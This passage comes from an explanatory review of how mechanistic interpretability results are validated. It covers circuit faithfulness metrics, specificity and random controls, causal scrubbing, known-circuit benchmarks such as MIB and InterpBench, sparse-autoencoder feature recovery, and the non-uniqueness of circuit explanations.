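where h₁, h₂ and so on are the values at each size, and the weights w are the distances between neighbouring sizes on the logarithmic scale. If the sizes are 1%, 10% and 100%, all three count equally. In one of their examples, one ranking recovers some of the behaviour even with the smallest circuits, while another recovers nothing until the circuit has about 1% of the network and then overshoots. The late ranking has the higher CPR (1.01 against 0.94), but the early one has the higher CRS (0.76 against 0.59). Since CRS treats every value above 1 as 1, it gives both rankings in the table the same score, so it cannot replace CMD.

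All three summaries can miss a backup outside the circuit, such as C′ in the four-unit network when the circuit is {B, C}.

### Removing the circuit

The next step is to ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the network running. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the effect with a score called kill, which is 1 minus completeness. Kill is 29% for {B, C}, so the set is missing something. Kill can exceed 100%, as it does for Wang and colleagues' IOI heads, because patching those heads lowers the logit difference more than patching every head in the model.

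A high kill does not show specificity, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablate the same circuit while the model does other tasks, and subtract the average damage:

net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

Suppose a circuit has a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3 on three others. The average damage is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.27, so net is 0.9 − 0.27 = 0.63. The −0.3 means that the ablation improved performance on the last task, and it is counted as 0 so that this improvement doesn't offset the damage on the other two.

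This check revealed a flaw in one of the tested methods. On Qwen3-1.7B, a version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net was negative on three of the five. It often chose the same heads for different tasks, and its sets overlapped by 28% on average, compared with 12% for exact patching.

The net score depends on which tasks are compared. It also penalises circuits for sharing components that both tasks really use. One of the other tasks was induction, which means continuing "A B … A" with B. If a head that detects repeated words helps with both induction and IOI, it belongs in both circuits, but including it lowers the net score of each.

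### Comparing the sets for different tasks

Researchers can also examine specificity by comparing the sets they find for many tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this for 46 tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. The tasks cover four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They ran attribution patching on every MLP neuron in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

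The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two tasks' sets of neurons as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, two tasks would share about 23% of their neurons in the first case and 6% in the second. Assigning the tasks to domains at random almost never gave such a large difference (p < 0.0001).

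The 3.0% overlap between tasks in different domains is low, but it is about 60 times the Jaccard index expected for two random sets of this size, which is about 0.05%. This may be partly because the neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

Overlap counts every neuron equally, so it cannot show whether the few shared neurons do most of the work. Han and colleagues therefore also ablated the neurons they had found for one task while the model did another. They gave these neurons the values they would take on the second task's alternative prompt. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

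| Domain of the ablated neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Across all pairs of tasks, the average drop was 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points between them. The within-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs, but this gap appears in every domain and in all six models. AlKhamissi and colleagues, who selected units by activity, had found specialised reasoning units in only a minority of their models, but they studied smaller models and used different tests.

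Tasks in the same domain also tend to have similar formats and vocabulary. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, so some of the overlap could come from the format. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can process the prompts but cannot do the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and everything else, but none between the three kinds of reasoning. This is evidence that format and vocabulary don't explain all of the overlap, but it is not conclusive, because GPT-2 is so much smaller that it may also distinguish formats less clearly.

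### Random and matched sets

Ablating any large set of components may damage a model, so researchers have to compare the proposed set with others of the same size. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for seven models and seven benchmarks, three of them on law. They scored neurons by activation times gradient on training questions, then zeroed the top 0.5% while the model answered test questions. Accuracy usually fell to almost zero, but they report that zeroing the same number of random neurons left performance almost unchanged.

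In the same paper, zeroing random neurons lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one legal benchmark from 35% to 10%, but raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on it from 14% to 44%. On PIQA, where each question has two options, GPT-OSS-20B scored 11% normally, 39% with random neurons zeroed and 23% with the supposedly important ones zeroed. Guessing would give 50%, so these scores probably depend heavily on whether the model answers in the expected format. One random set is therefore not enough for a comparison. If a researcher draws 100 random sets and none does as much damage as the proposed set, the result is unlikely to be luck.

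Beating random sets also doesn't show that a set is specific to its task. In the two Qwen3 models, zeroing the neurons selected for one benchmark reduced accuracy on nearly all the others to almost zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sets for the seven benchmarks each contained 5,570 neurons, 2,055 of which were in every set. After Onami and colleagues removed such shared neurons from the sets, zeroing the remaining neurons in a set reduced accuracy only on the benchmark used to find them.

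Random circuits can be easy to beat. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared known circuits with 100 random ones, each built by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a given size. The circuits for IOI and the greater-than task were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Random circuits of that size still lack a tenth of the connections, and losing a few important ones may be enough to break them.

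A stricter control matches the proposed set layer by layer. If a circuit has five heads in layer 9 and two in layer 10, each control set has five other heads from layer 9 and two others from layer 10. This catches a method that finds the right layers but not the right components. Eswar and colleagues used this control in their comparison of rankings and found that the choice of layers accounted for much of attribution's advantage. A researcher who suspects that large activations explain the damage can match the sets on activation size too. Matching becomes impossible when the circuit contains most of a layer, because too few other components are left.

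### Untrained networks

Some methods give convincing results even when there is nothing to find. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a check for this. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. The researchers replaced the classifier's learned parameters with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back, and computed the maps again. If a method explains what a network has learned, its maps should change greatly.

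Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same maps after the network's parameters were randomized. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM changed as they should. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the correlation between the signed scores and the original ones had dropped to zero almost immediately. Looking at the maps was therefore a poor way to judge them. An edge detector, which does not use the classifier, produces similar pictures.

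In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it had to memorise the answers. They then compared each method's maps for this network with its maps for a normally trained one. If a method's maps are the same for both networks, they cannot explain how the images relate to their correct labels.

A researcher can apply the first check to components by repeating the whole search on an untrained copy of the model. The raw effects, the overlap between tasks and the clarity of the feature labels, which Heap and colleagues compared for SAE features, are better measures here than faithfulness. An untrained model's logit difference is close to zero with or without ablation, so the faithfulness formula divides by a number near zero.

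If a method fails this check, its result does not reflect anything the model learned. Passing shows only that the result depends on the model's parameters, and the method could still have picked the wrong components.

### New prompts and new templates

A circuit may fit only the prompts on which researchers found it. The simplest precaution is to search on one set of prompts and measure on another, as Onami and colleagues and Vaidyanathan and colleagues do. But both sets may allow the same shortcut. Suppose that the correct name always comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A circuit that copies the first name would then be right every time, even on prompts with new names. Researchers could detect this with prompts that begin "When John and Mary" instead, so that the correct name comes second.

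Mueller and colleagues include both kinds of variation in their benchmark. Its private IOI test set has names and objects that do not occur in the public data, and its arithmetic problems come in six wordings. If a circuit fails on a new template, it may have been wrong from the start, or the model may use different components for the new wording. Repeating the search on the new template can help distinguish these explanations.

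### Three hypothesis tests

An average can hide large differences between prompts, and a small effect can be due to chance. Shi and colleagues turned three requirements for a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On each prompt, compare the circuit's score with the full model's. If the two are equivalent, each should come out ahead about half the time. The circuit fails if the share is significantly outside the range from 40% to 60%.
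- **Independence.** Remove the circuit and record how well the rest of the model does on each prompt. These scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores. The circuit fails if they are related more strongly than they would be after shuffling the prompts.
- **Minimality.** Remove one connection from the circuit and measure the change. For comparison, add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the new connections. The circuit fails if any of its own connections matters no more than most of these random additions.

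They applied the tests to six circuits. Two were in transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four were circuits that researchers had found in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
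| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the four circuits from trained models passed all three tests. The two from GPT-2 small, the only one of these models trained for general use, passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and about 20% of the IOI circuit's without making either circuit noticeably less faithful.

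A failure can be less serious than it sounds. The equivalence test depends only on which score is higher, not on the size of the difference. A circuit whose logit difference is always 0.01 below the model's would fail, while one that is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half would pass. The independence test may detect a relationship that has little to do with the circuit. For example, if some names are more common than others, both the full model and the remainder may score higher on prompts where the correct name is common.

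The minimality test removes connections one at a time, so it would wrongly label both members of an OR pair as unnecessary. Passing the test can also be weak evidence that a connection matters. In the Python circuit, the random additions had almost no effect, so the circuit's own connections needed only tiny effects to pass.

A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when that test finds no significant problem, so passing is easier with fewer prompts. At the usual 5% level, a circuit that beats the model on 8 of 10 prompts passes the equivalence test, but one that beats it on 80 of 100 fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these two tests miss a real difference.

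### Would another sample give the same circuit?

These tests take the circuit as given. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much the circuit changes when a researcher repeats the search. They used IOI, verb agreement and the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each, they drew 100 new datasets by bootstrapping (picking prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed), ran EAP-IG on every dataset, and compared the resulting sets of connections.

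When the researchers resampled the prompts, the average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.56. Two circuits of the same size with this index share about 72% of their connections. The circuits were more alike when the researchers paraphrased the prompts (0.80) or generated new ones (0.79). Resampling the same prompts oddly changed the circuits more than writing new ones, possibly because a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts. The average for paraphrasing also excludes verb agreement, so it does not cover the same tasks.

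Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to how much a connection's effect varies between prompts. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean, and with EAP's estimates it was often larger than the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves an uncertainty of only 5%. But when many connections score close to the cutoff, shifts of 5% are enough to move some of them in or out of the circuit.

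The circuits in this study were also often very small and unfaithful. Those for IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama had 3 to 12 connections, and their answers differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts. Replacing one connection in a circuit of seven lowers the Jaccard index to 6/8 = 0.75. Larger and more faithful circuits might be more stable, or have a stable core that is obscured because the index counts all connections equally.

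Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This check can detect when a list of components is more precise than the data justify, but not when a method makes the same mistake every time, as with the stable but poor rankings in Eswar and colleagues' comparison.

### Testing the explanation

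A researcher who has found the right components may still be wrong about what they do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test for complete explanations, in which an explanation is a small diagram showing which property of the input each important component is supposed to represent. If the explanation is right, replacing a component's activation with its activation on another input that has the same property should not worsen the network's performance on the task.

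For example, a network receives three numbers and has to report whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and a fourth component, C, does not matter. The test goes as follows:

1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is "yes".
2. Start at the output. D is supposed to represent the answer, so pick another input with the same answer at random, such as (8, 0, 4).
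3. Go back to the components that feed D. For the new input, A should represent "yes" and B "no". Take A's activation from any input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 1, 9), and B's from any input whose second number is not, such as (7, 2, 5).
4. Give C its activation on a completely random input.
5. Compute D and the output from these activations, and measure the loss against the original answer. Repeat many times and take the average.

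If the hypothesis is right, D combines a "yes" and a "no" and the output is still "yes". But if A actually checks whether the first number is above 5, its activation on (4, 1, 9) means "no", so the output changes to "no" and the loss rises. Ablating C while keeping A and B would not reveal this mistake, because A and B are the right components.

The result is the share of performance that survives:

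recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − normal loss)

Redwood Research tested a small transformer trained to classify whether parentheses are balanced. Explanations covering part of its mechanism recovered 84% and 88%, while the full explanation recovered 72%. The score fell because a more specific explanation allows more swaps, and the full one mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. For induction in a two-layer model, the standard explanation recovered only 35%. This rose to 86% after the researchers revised the explanation so that the attention head could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added more routes for information.

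Such a percentage is hard to interpret. One of the researchers later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what it meant, and proposed judging explanations by their uses, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. A reader worried that the test is too strict. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* replies that an explanation in this form implies that the swaps will do no harm, so it cannot be entirely true if they do. This seems right for complete explanations, but a researcher may reasonably want to claim less.

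Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Redwood Research lists several reasons:

- The test cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data.
- It needs other inputs with exactly the same property, and for a rare combination of words there may be none.
- An explanation that leaves out harmful components, such as the negative name movers, can score too well because scrubbing disables them.

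*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* adds that the test accepts any explanation that gets a component's inputs and outputs right. If a component sorts a list, the test can confirm that it sorts but not which sorting method it uses.

The same post shows that errors can cancel out. Suppose a model is meant to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is always 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. A researcher wrongly claims that the model ignores the last entry, so the test replaces that entry at random. In a quarter of cases, a 1 becomes −1, which reduces the error from 2 to 0. In another quarter, a −1 becomes 1, which increases it to 4. In the remaining half, nothing changes. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the performance. Checking the loss on each input separately would reveal the mistake.

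## Comparing methods on benchmarks and on networks with known answers

Causal scrubbing and the other tests described so far evaluate a single circuit or explanation. They do not show how reliable the method that produced it is, because a method may work well for IOI in GPT-2 small and badly elsewhere. Researchers can check a method by trying it on networks whose mechanism they already know, or by comparing it with other methods on many tasks and models under the same rules.

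### Building a network around a circuit

The most direct way to know a network's mechanism is to build the network from a known program. Tracr, which Lindner, Kramár and colleagues released in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Suppose a program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". The first step assigns 1 to every "x" and 0 to every other character, and the second step averages these numbers over the text so far. The compiler assigns each variable its own directions in the residual stream, then sets the weights so that an MLP layer does the first step and an attention head does the second. The rest of the network does nothing, so a researcher can tell from the program which components make up the correct circuit.

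Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. They have no superposition, because each variable has its own directions, and they have no backup heads or neurons that serve several functions. A method that fails on them has a serious problem, but success on them is only weak evidence that a method works on ordinary models.

InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues published in 2024, is a compromise. Its models get their weights from gradient descent, but the training makes them follow a circuit that the researchers chose in advance. It has three goals:

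- The model should give the right answers.
- If the researchers swap a circuit component's activation between two inputs, the output should change exactly as it would if they swapped the matching variable in the intended algorithm.
- If they swap the activation of a component outside the circuit, the output should not change.

Mueller and colleagues trained a model in this way for their benchmark, MIB, using a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The model has 6 layers with 4 heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, while GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 768 dimensions. Even so, training took 70 hours on one high-end GPU.

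Such a model is closer to an ordinary network than a compiled program is, but training for the third goal removes much of what makes real circuits hard to find. A negative name mover or a backup head outside the intended circuit would violate that goal. The model also does only one task, so testing a method on it can't show whether the method confuses task-specific components with ones that every task needs.

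### Scoring against a known circuit

When researchers know the correct connections, they can score a proposed circuit by its precision, the share of proposed connections that are correct, and its recall, the share of correct connections it includes. If the true circuit has 10 connections and a method proposes 20, of which 8 are correct, precision is 40% and recall is 80%.

Both numbers depend on where the method cuts off its ranking. Mueller and colleagues therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct connection ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose a method ranks five connections in the order correct, incorrect, incorrect, correct, incorrect. The first correct connection ranks above all three incorrect ones and the second ranks above one, so four of the six pairs are in the right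 order and the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

A method can have a fairly high AUROC and still find a poor circuit, because wrong connections far outnumber correct ones. Mueller and colleagues' small model has at least 460 connections (more if each head's inputs count separately). At an AUROC of 0.81, the average correct connection would rank below roughly 85 wrong ones.

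Which connections are correct can also depend on the type of ablation, as Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer showed.

### The benchmark's circuit track

MIB's circuit track has four tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic (adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits) because researchers had already studied them extensively. They added two less-studied tasks to guard against methods that work only on familiar examples. One is a set of multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt. The other is ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part.

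The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each is tested only on tasks it can do, which leaves 12 model-task combinations if addition and subtraction count separately. Researchers submit either a score for every component or one circuit at each of nine sizes, and the leaderboard evaluates the submissions on data the researchers have not seen.

The benchmark measures circuit size in connections so that circuits made of different units can be compared. A whole component counts as all its outgoing connections, so early components add a lot to a circuit's size. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small feeds 132 later heads, 12 MLP blocks and the output, and these connections make up about 1.2% of the network's total. The head therefore can't be included in any of the four smallest circuits, which may contain at most 1%. Mueller and colleagues think this is why methods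 that select components instead of connections did badly.

The table gives the AUROC on the known circuit, where higher is better, and the CMD (the distance from perfect faithfulness) in ordinary models, where lower is better. All the methods score connections:

| Method | Known circuit | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | ARC easy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
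| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

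Mueller and colleagues name EAP-IG over inputs as the best method on average, but its lead depends on the measure. CMD measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's. If addition and subtraction count as one result, the average CMD in ordinary models is 0.068 for EAP-IG over inputs and 0.075 for plain EAP with counterfactual values, and the whole difference comes from IOI in Qwen. On CPR, which is higher for circuits that produce a high logit difference, EAP-IG over inputs averages 1.56 and plain EAP averages 0.93. Integrated gradients therefore helped much more with finding connections that raise the right answer than with matching the model's behaviour.

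### Why exact patching did badly

Exact patching came first for IOI in GPT-2, but it was far behind in Qwen and did worse than a random order on the known circuit, even though it measures the true effect of every connection. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, or because patching one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. They add that the learned mask, which considers many connections at once, did not come first either.

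The second explanation cannot account for the gap between exact patching and EAP, because EAP also scores each connection separately. EAP estimates the same effects that exact patching measures, yet its AUROC is 0.73, compared with 0.28 for exact patching. Reversing the exact ranking would give 0.72, almost the same as EAP. This may be a coincidence, but it could also result from a mismatch in signs that put correct connections with large exact effects at the bottom of the ranking. The 0.28 is therefore weak evidence against exact patching in general.

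EAP did much better with counterfactual values than with means in ordinary models, but on the known circuit it did slightly worse with counterfactual values (AUROC 0.73) than with means (0.78) or optimal ablation (0.77). Mueller and colleagues expected the advantage in ordinary models, partly because the evaluation there also ablates with counterfactual values. Scoring by AUROC involves no ablation, so part of that advantage may come from using the same intervention for the search and the test.

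The two kinds of evidence also conflict for information flow routes, a method that scores a connection by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input, without intervening on the network. On the known circuit it scored 0.71, the same as EAP-IG over inputs, but its circuits in ordinary models were often little better than random ones. One small model with one circuit is too little evidence to tell which result is more typical, and the benchmark would be more informative with dozens of known circuits.

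### The 2025 shared task

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition built on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and most of the methods improved existing ways of scoring components instead of inventing new ones.

Mondorf and colleagues combined methods, and their best entry averages the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a learned mask whose training starts from EAP-IG's scores. For IOI in GPT-2, its CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG over inputs. They submitted results for only three combinations of model and task.

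Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they selected connections. Some connections help on one set of prompts and hurt on another, so they resampled the training data many times and dropped the connections whose scores did not keep a consistent sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the connections with the highest positive scores and filled the rest with those whose scores were largest in absolute value. This entry performed about as well as EAP-IG over inputs, although Arad and colleagues single it out for its CMD. Of nine results, three were better, three were the same and three were worse. One of the worse results was a CMD of 0.45 for multiple choice in Llama, where EAP-IG over inputs had 0.14.

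Such small differences mean little here, because the baselines' scores, reported by Mueller and colleagues, are for the public test set, while the entries were scored on the private one. The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output. Their method had a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2, the most studied example, but 0.57 for the same task in Qwen. This is a good reason not to judge a method by the most studied example. None of the entries has a score on the known circuit.

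### A score of 5.6

In September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution led the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues report that it beat the runner-up on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

CPR has no upper limit, because a circuit's logit difference can be any number of times larger than the full model's. The complete network always has a faithfulness of 1, so smaller circuits must be far above 1 to bring the average to 5.6. If every circuit up to half the network had the same faithfulness, that value would have to be about 7. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, and ablating everything gives −2. A faithfulness of 7 then means a logit difference of −2 + 7 × 6 = 40. Such a circuit is very good at producing the right answer but behaves quite unlike the model it came from.

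Choosing connections instead of whole components probably makes such scores easier to reach, since a circuit can keep a head's helpful connections and drop its harmful ones. When Arora and colleagues ranked whole heads and MLP blocks, they got an average CPR of 2.06 on the public test set. Older masks that also selected whole components, and were trained separately at many sizes, scored only 0.21 lower.

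Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no ceiling and depends mostly on large circuits. Ranking components at random scores about 0.25, only because faithfulness has to rise to 1 as the circuit grows from half the network to all of it. They therefore add a measure called compactness, based on the share of prompts on which the circuit still gives the original answer a higher logit than the counterfactual one. Compactness averages this share over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so small circuits count for more, and a huge logit difference adds nothing to the score. On this measure, Matryoshka Attribution scores higher than integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly lower for others. Its advantage in finding small circuits that preserve the answer is therefore much less clear than its lead on CPR, where it scores 5.6 against 1.95.

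In the benchmark's models, Matryoshka Attribution and the weaker gradient methods rank the attention heads similarly but the MLP blocks differently. Exact patching and the stronger gradient methods agree more closely with Matryoshka Attribution.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka Attribution with their JuntaLearner in October 2026, using the circuits of heads and MLP blocks that Arora and colleagues had released. The 5.6 is for a different set of circuits, made of connections. Matryoshka Attribution had a higher CPR and a better CRS. CRS ignores overshoot, so the method's advantage in faithfulness does not come entirely from overshoot. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, kill and net.

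Each method did best on the tests that most resembled its training. Matryoshka Attribution trains by patching everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself. The comparison used only one training run per combination, and the kill and net scores used as few as 17 prompt pairs for some question-answering tasks. Those two scores also covered only attention heads. For IOI in GPT-2, patching the first MLP block alone destroys performance on every task, so all circuits containing it would have looked equally necessary.

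### Planted features

Researchers can similarly test learned features by planting features in a small model and checking whether a sparse autoencoder finds them. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used the toy model of superposition described earlier, with 32 features of decreasing importance and 8 dimensions. After training, the model had dropped the 10 least important features and stored the other 22 in overlapping directions.

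Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the model's activations and compared a good one that keeps 4 features per input with a degraded one that keeps 13. A common test counts a planted feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some SAE feature's decoder direction is at least 0.90.

To test whether a match also worked causally, Bal gave the model inputs containing only one planted feature, set the matching SAE feature to zero, and measured the change in the model's output. In the good SAE, the typical ablation changed the planted feature's output about 169 times as much as it changed the other features' outputs on average. In the degraded SAE, the median effect was exactly zero. For 17 of the 22 planted features, the best match did not fire on any of 500 inputs that contained the feature, so setting it to zero changed nothing. Bal calls such matches causally inert.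 Two of the 22 matches in the good SAE were also inert.

The abstract describes the 17 of 22 as up to 77% of the features that passed the similarity test, but this does not fit the rest of the paper, because the 17 include matches below the threshold and SAEs with this setting recovered only 11% of the planted features on average. When Bal retrained both SAEs with stricter control over randomness, 18 of the 22 features passed in the degraded SAE, and 3 of those were inert (17%). In the good SAE, all 22 passed, and 2 were inert (9%). These are fairer estimates of how often the similarity test misleads, although they come from one training run each. The jump to 18 recovered features shows how much two SAEs with the same settings can differ.

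### How a perfect match can be silent

Similarity tests use the decoder, which determines what an SAE feature adds to the reconstruction, but the encoder determines whether the feature fires. The encoder and decoder can be mismatched for different reasons.

One comes from superposition. In the earlier example of two features stored in one dimension, with directions 1 and −1, suppose the SAE learns a feature with direction 1. Ignoring sign, it matches both planted features perfectly. The encoder computes 1 when the first is present, so the SAE feature fires, but it computes −1 when the second is present, and the ReLU turns that into 0. All five inert matches in the retrained SAEs were of this kind. In the good SAE, the two inert matches had similarities above 0.999, and both SAE features fired every time the opposite planted feature was present.

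Using signed similarity removes this problem, because the second planted feature would then score −1 and fail the test. Better training would not help, since a more accurate SAE only matches the shared direction more closely. An inert match does not mean that the SAE has missed the feature. The SAE also has to reconstruct the inputs where that feature is present, so it may well represent the feature some other way.

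The other reason is the TopK rule. An SAE feature can point in the right direction but never activate because other features always score higher. Bal attributes most of the 17 inert matches in the first degraded SAE to this.

An inert feature can still be useful for steering. In the example, setting the SAE feature to −1 produces the second planted feature, although the encoder would never give it that value. In the good SAE, steering this way changed the intended output 203 and 310 times as much as other outputs, while ablating the same SAE features had no effect. A researcher who steered with these features would conclude that they work very well, even though monitoring them would not detect the planted ones.

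Bal also tried the test on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. Nobody knows the true directions, so Bal estimated each one from the difference in average activation between eight prompts about the concept and eight others, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and one of their matches was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often matches are inert. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal leaves open whether that feature responds to all eight concepts or the estimated directions have something in common.

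## When different sets of components pass the same tests

In an ordinary model, researchers know only that a set of components has passed certain tests, and other sets might pass them too. In the four-unit network from the first section, with output 5·B + 2·max(C, C′), the circuits {B, C} and {B, C′} both have perfect faithfulness. Any set that contains B and at least one of C and C′, with or without A, gives the full output when everything else is zeroed, so 6 of the 16 possible sets pass.

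Faithfulness tests sufficiency, so every sufficient set passes. A perfect score for {B, C} shows that these two units can produce the output. To conclude that they are the network's mechanism, a researcher would also have to rule out the other sets that pass.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, point out that papers routinely refer to "the circuit" for a task without checking whether there is only one. They studied networks small enough to check. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every way of deleting neurons and connections from this network and found 85 subnetworks that still gave the right answer on all the test data.

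They then interpreted each circuit as a series of logic gates by choosing a cutoff for every neuron and treating activations above it as 1 and the rest as 0. The same neuron can be a different gate depending on the cutoff. Suppose its activation is 2 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 0 when both are 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, the neuron is on unless both inputs are 1 (a NAND gate). With a cutoff of 1.5, it is on only when both inputs are 0 (a NOR gate). One circuit in another XOR network had 24 consistent interpretations. In half of them, one first-layer neuron was NAND and its neighbour was NOR, and in the other half they were swapped. The 85 circuits in the main example had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 536 each.

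Starting from an algorithm did not give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons in the network that could represent the intermediate gates. They counted a match as perfect if swapping the neurons' activations between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

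Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the number, but only up to four gates.

These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a useless extra part, as {B, C} and {A, B, C} do. XOR also has just four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. But NAND and NOR are conflicting explanations of what one neuron computes. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

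Méloux and colleagues think the importance of uniqueness depends on the purpose of the explanation. If researchers only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so is good enough. If they want to know how it works, they need stricter criteria than the current ones, but such criteria may not exist. In classical mechanics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so experiments can't distinguish between them.

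### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS), described earlier, gives a researcher more freedom than a search over groups of neurons. It rotates the activation vector and then swaps some of the new coordinates between two runs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function φ:

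patched = φ⁻¹(φ(b), with some coordinates taken from φ(a))

Here b is the activation vector in the current run and a is the one from the other run. They proved that for any algorithm that solves the task, some φ makes the network match it perfectly, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No two inputs give the same activations in any layer.
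- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network itself solves the task.

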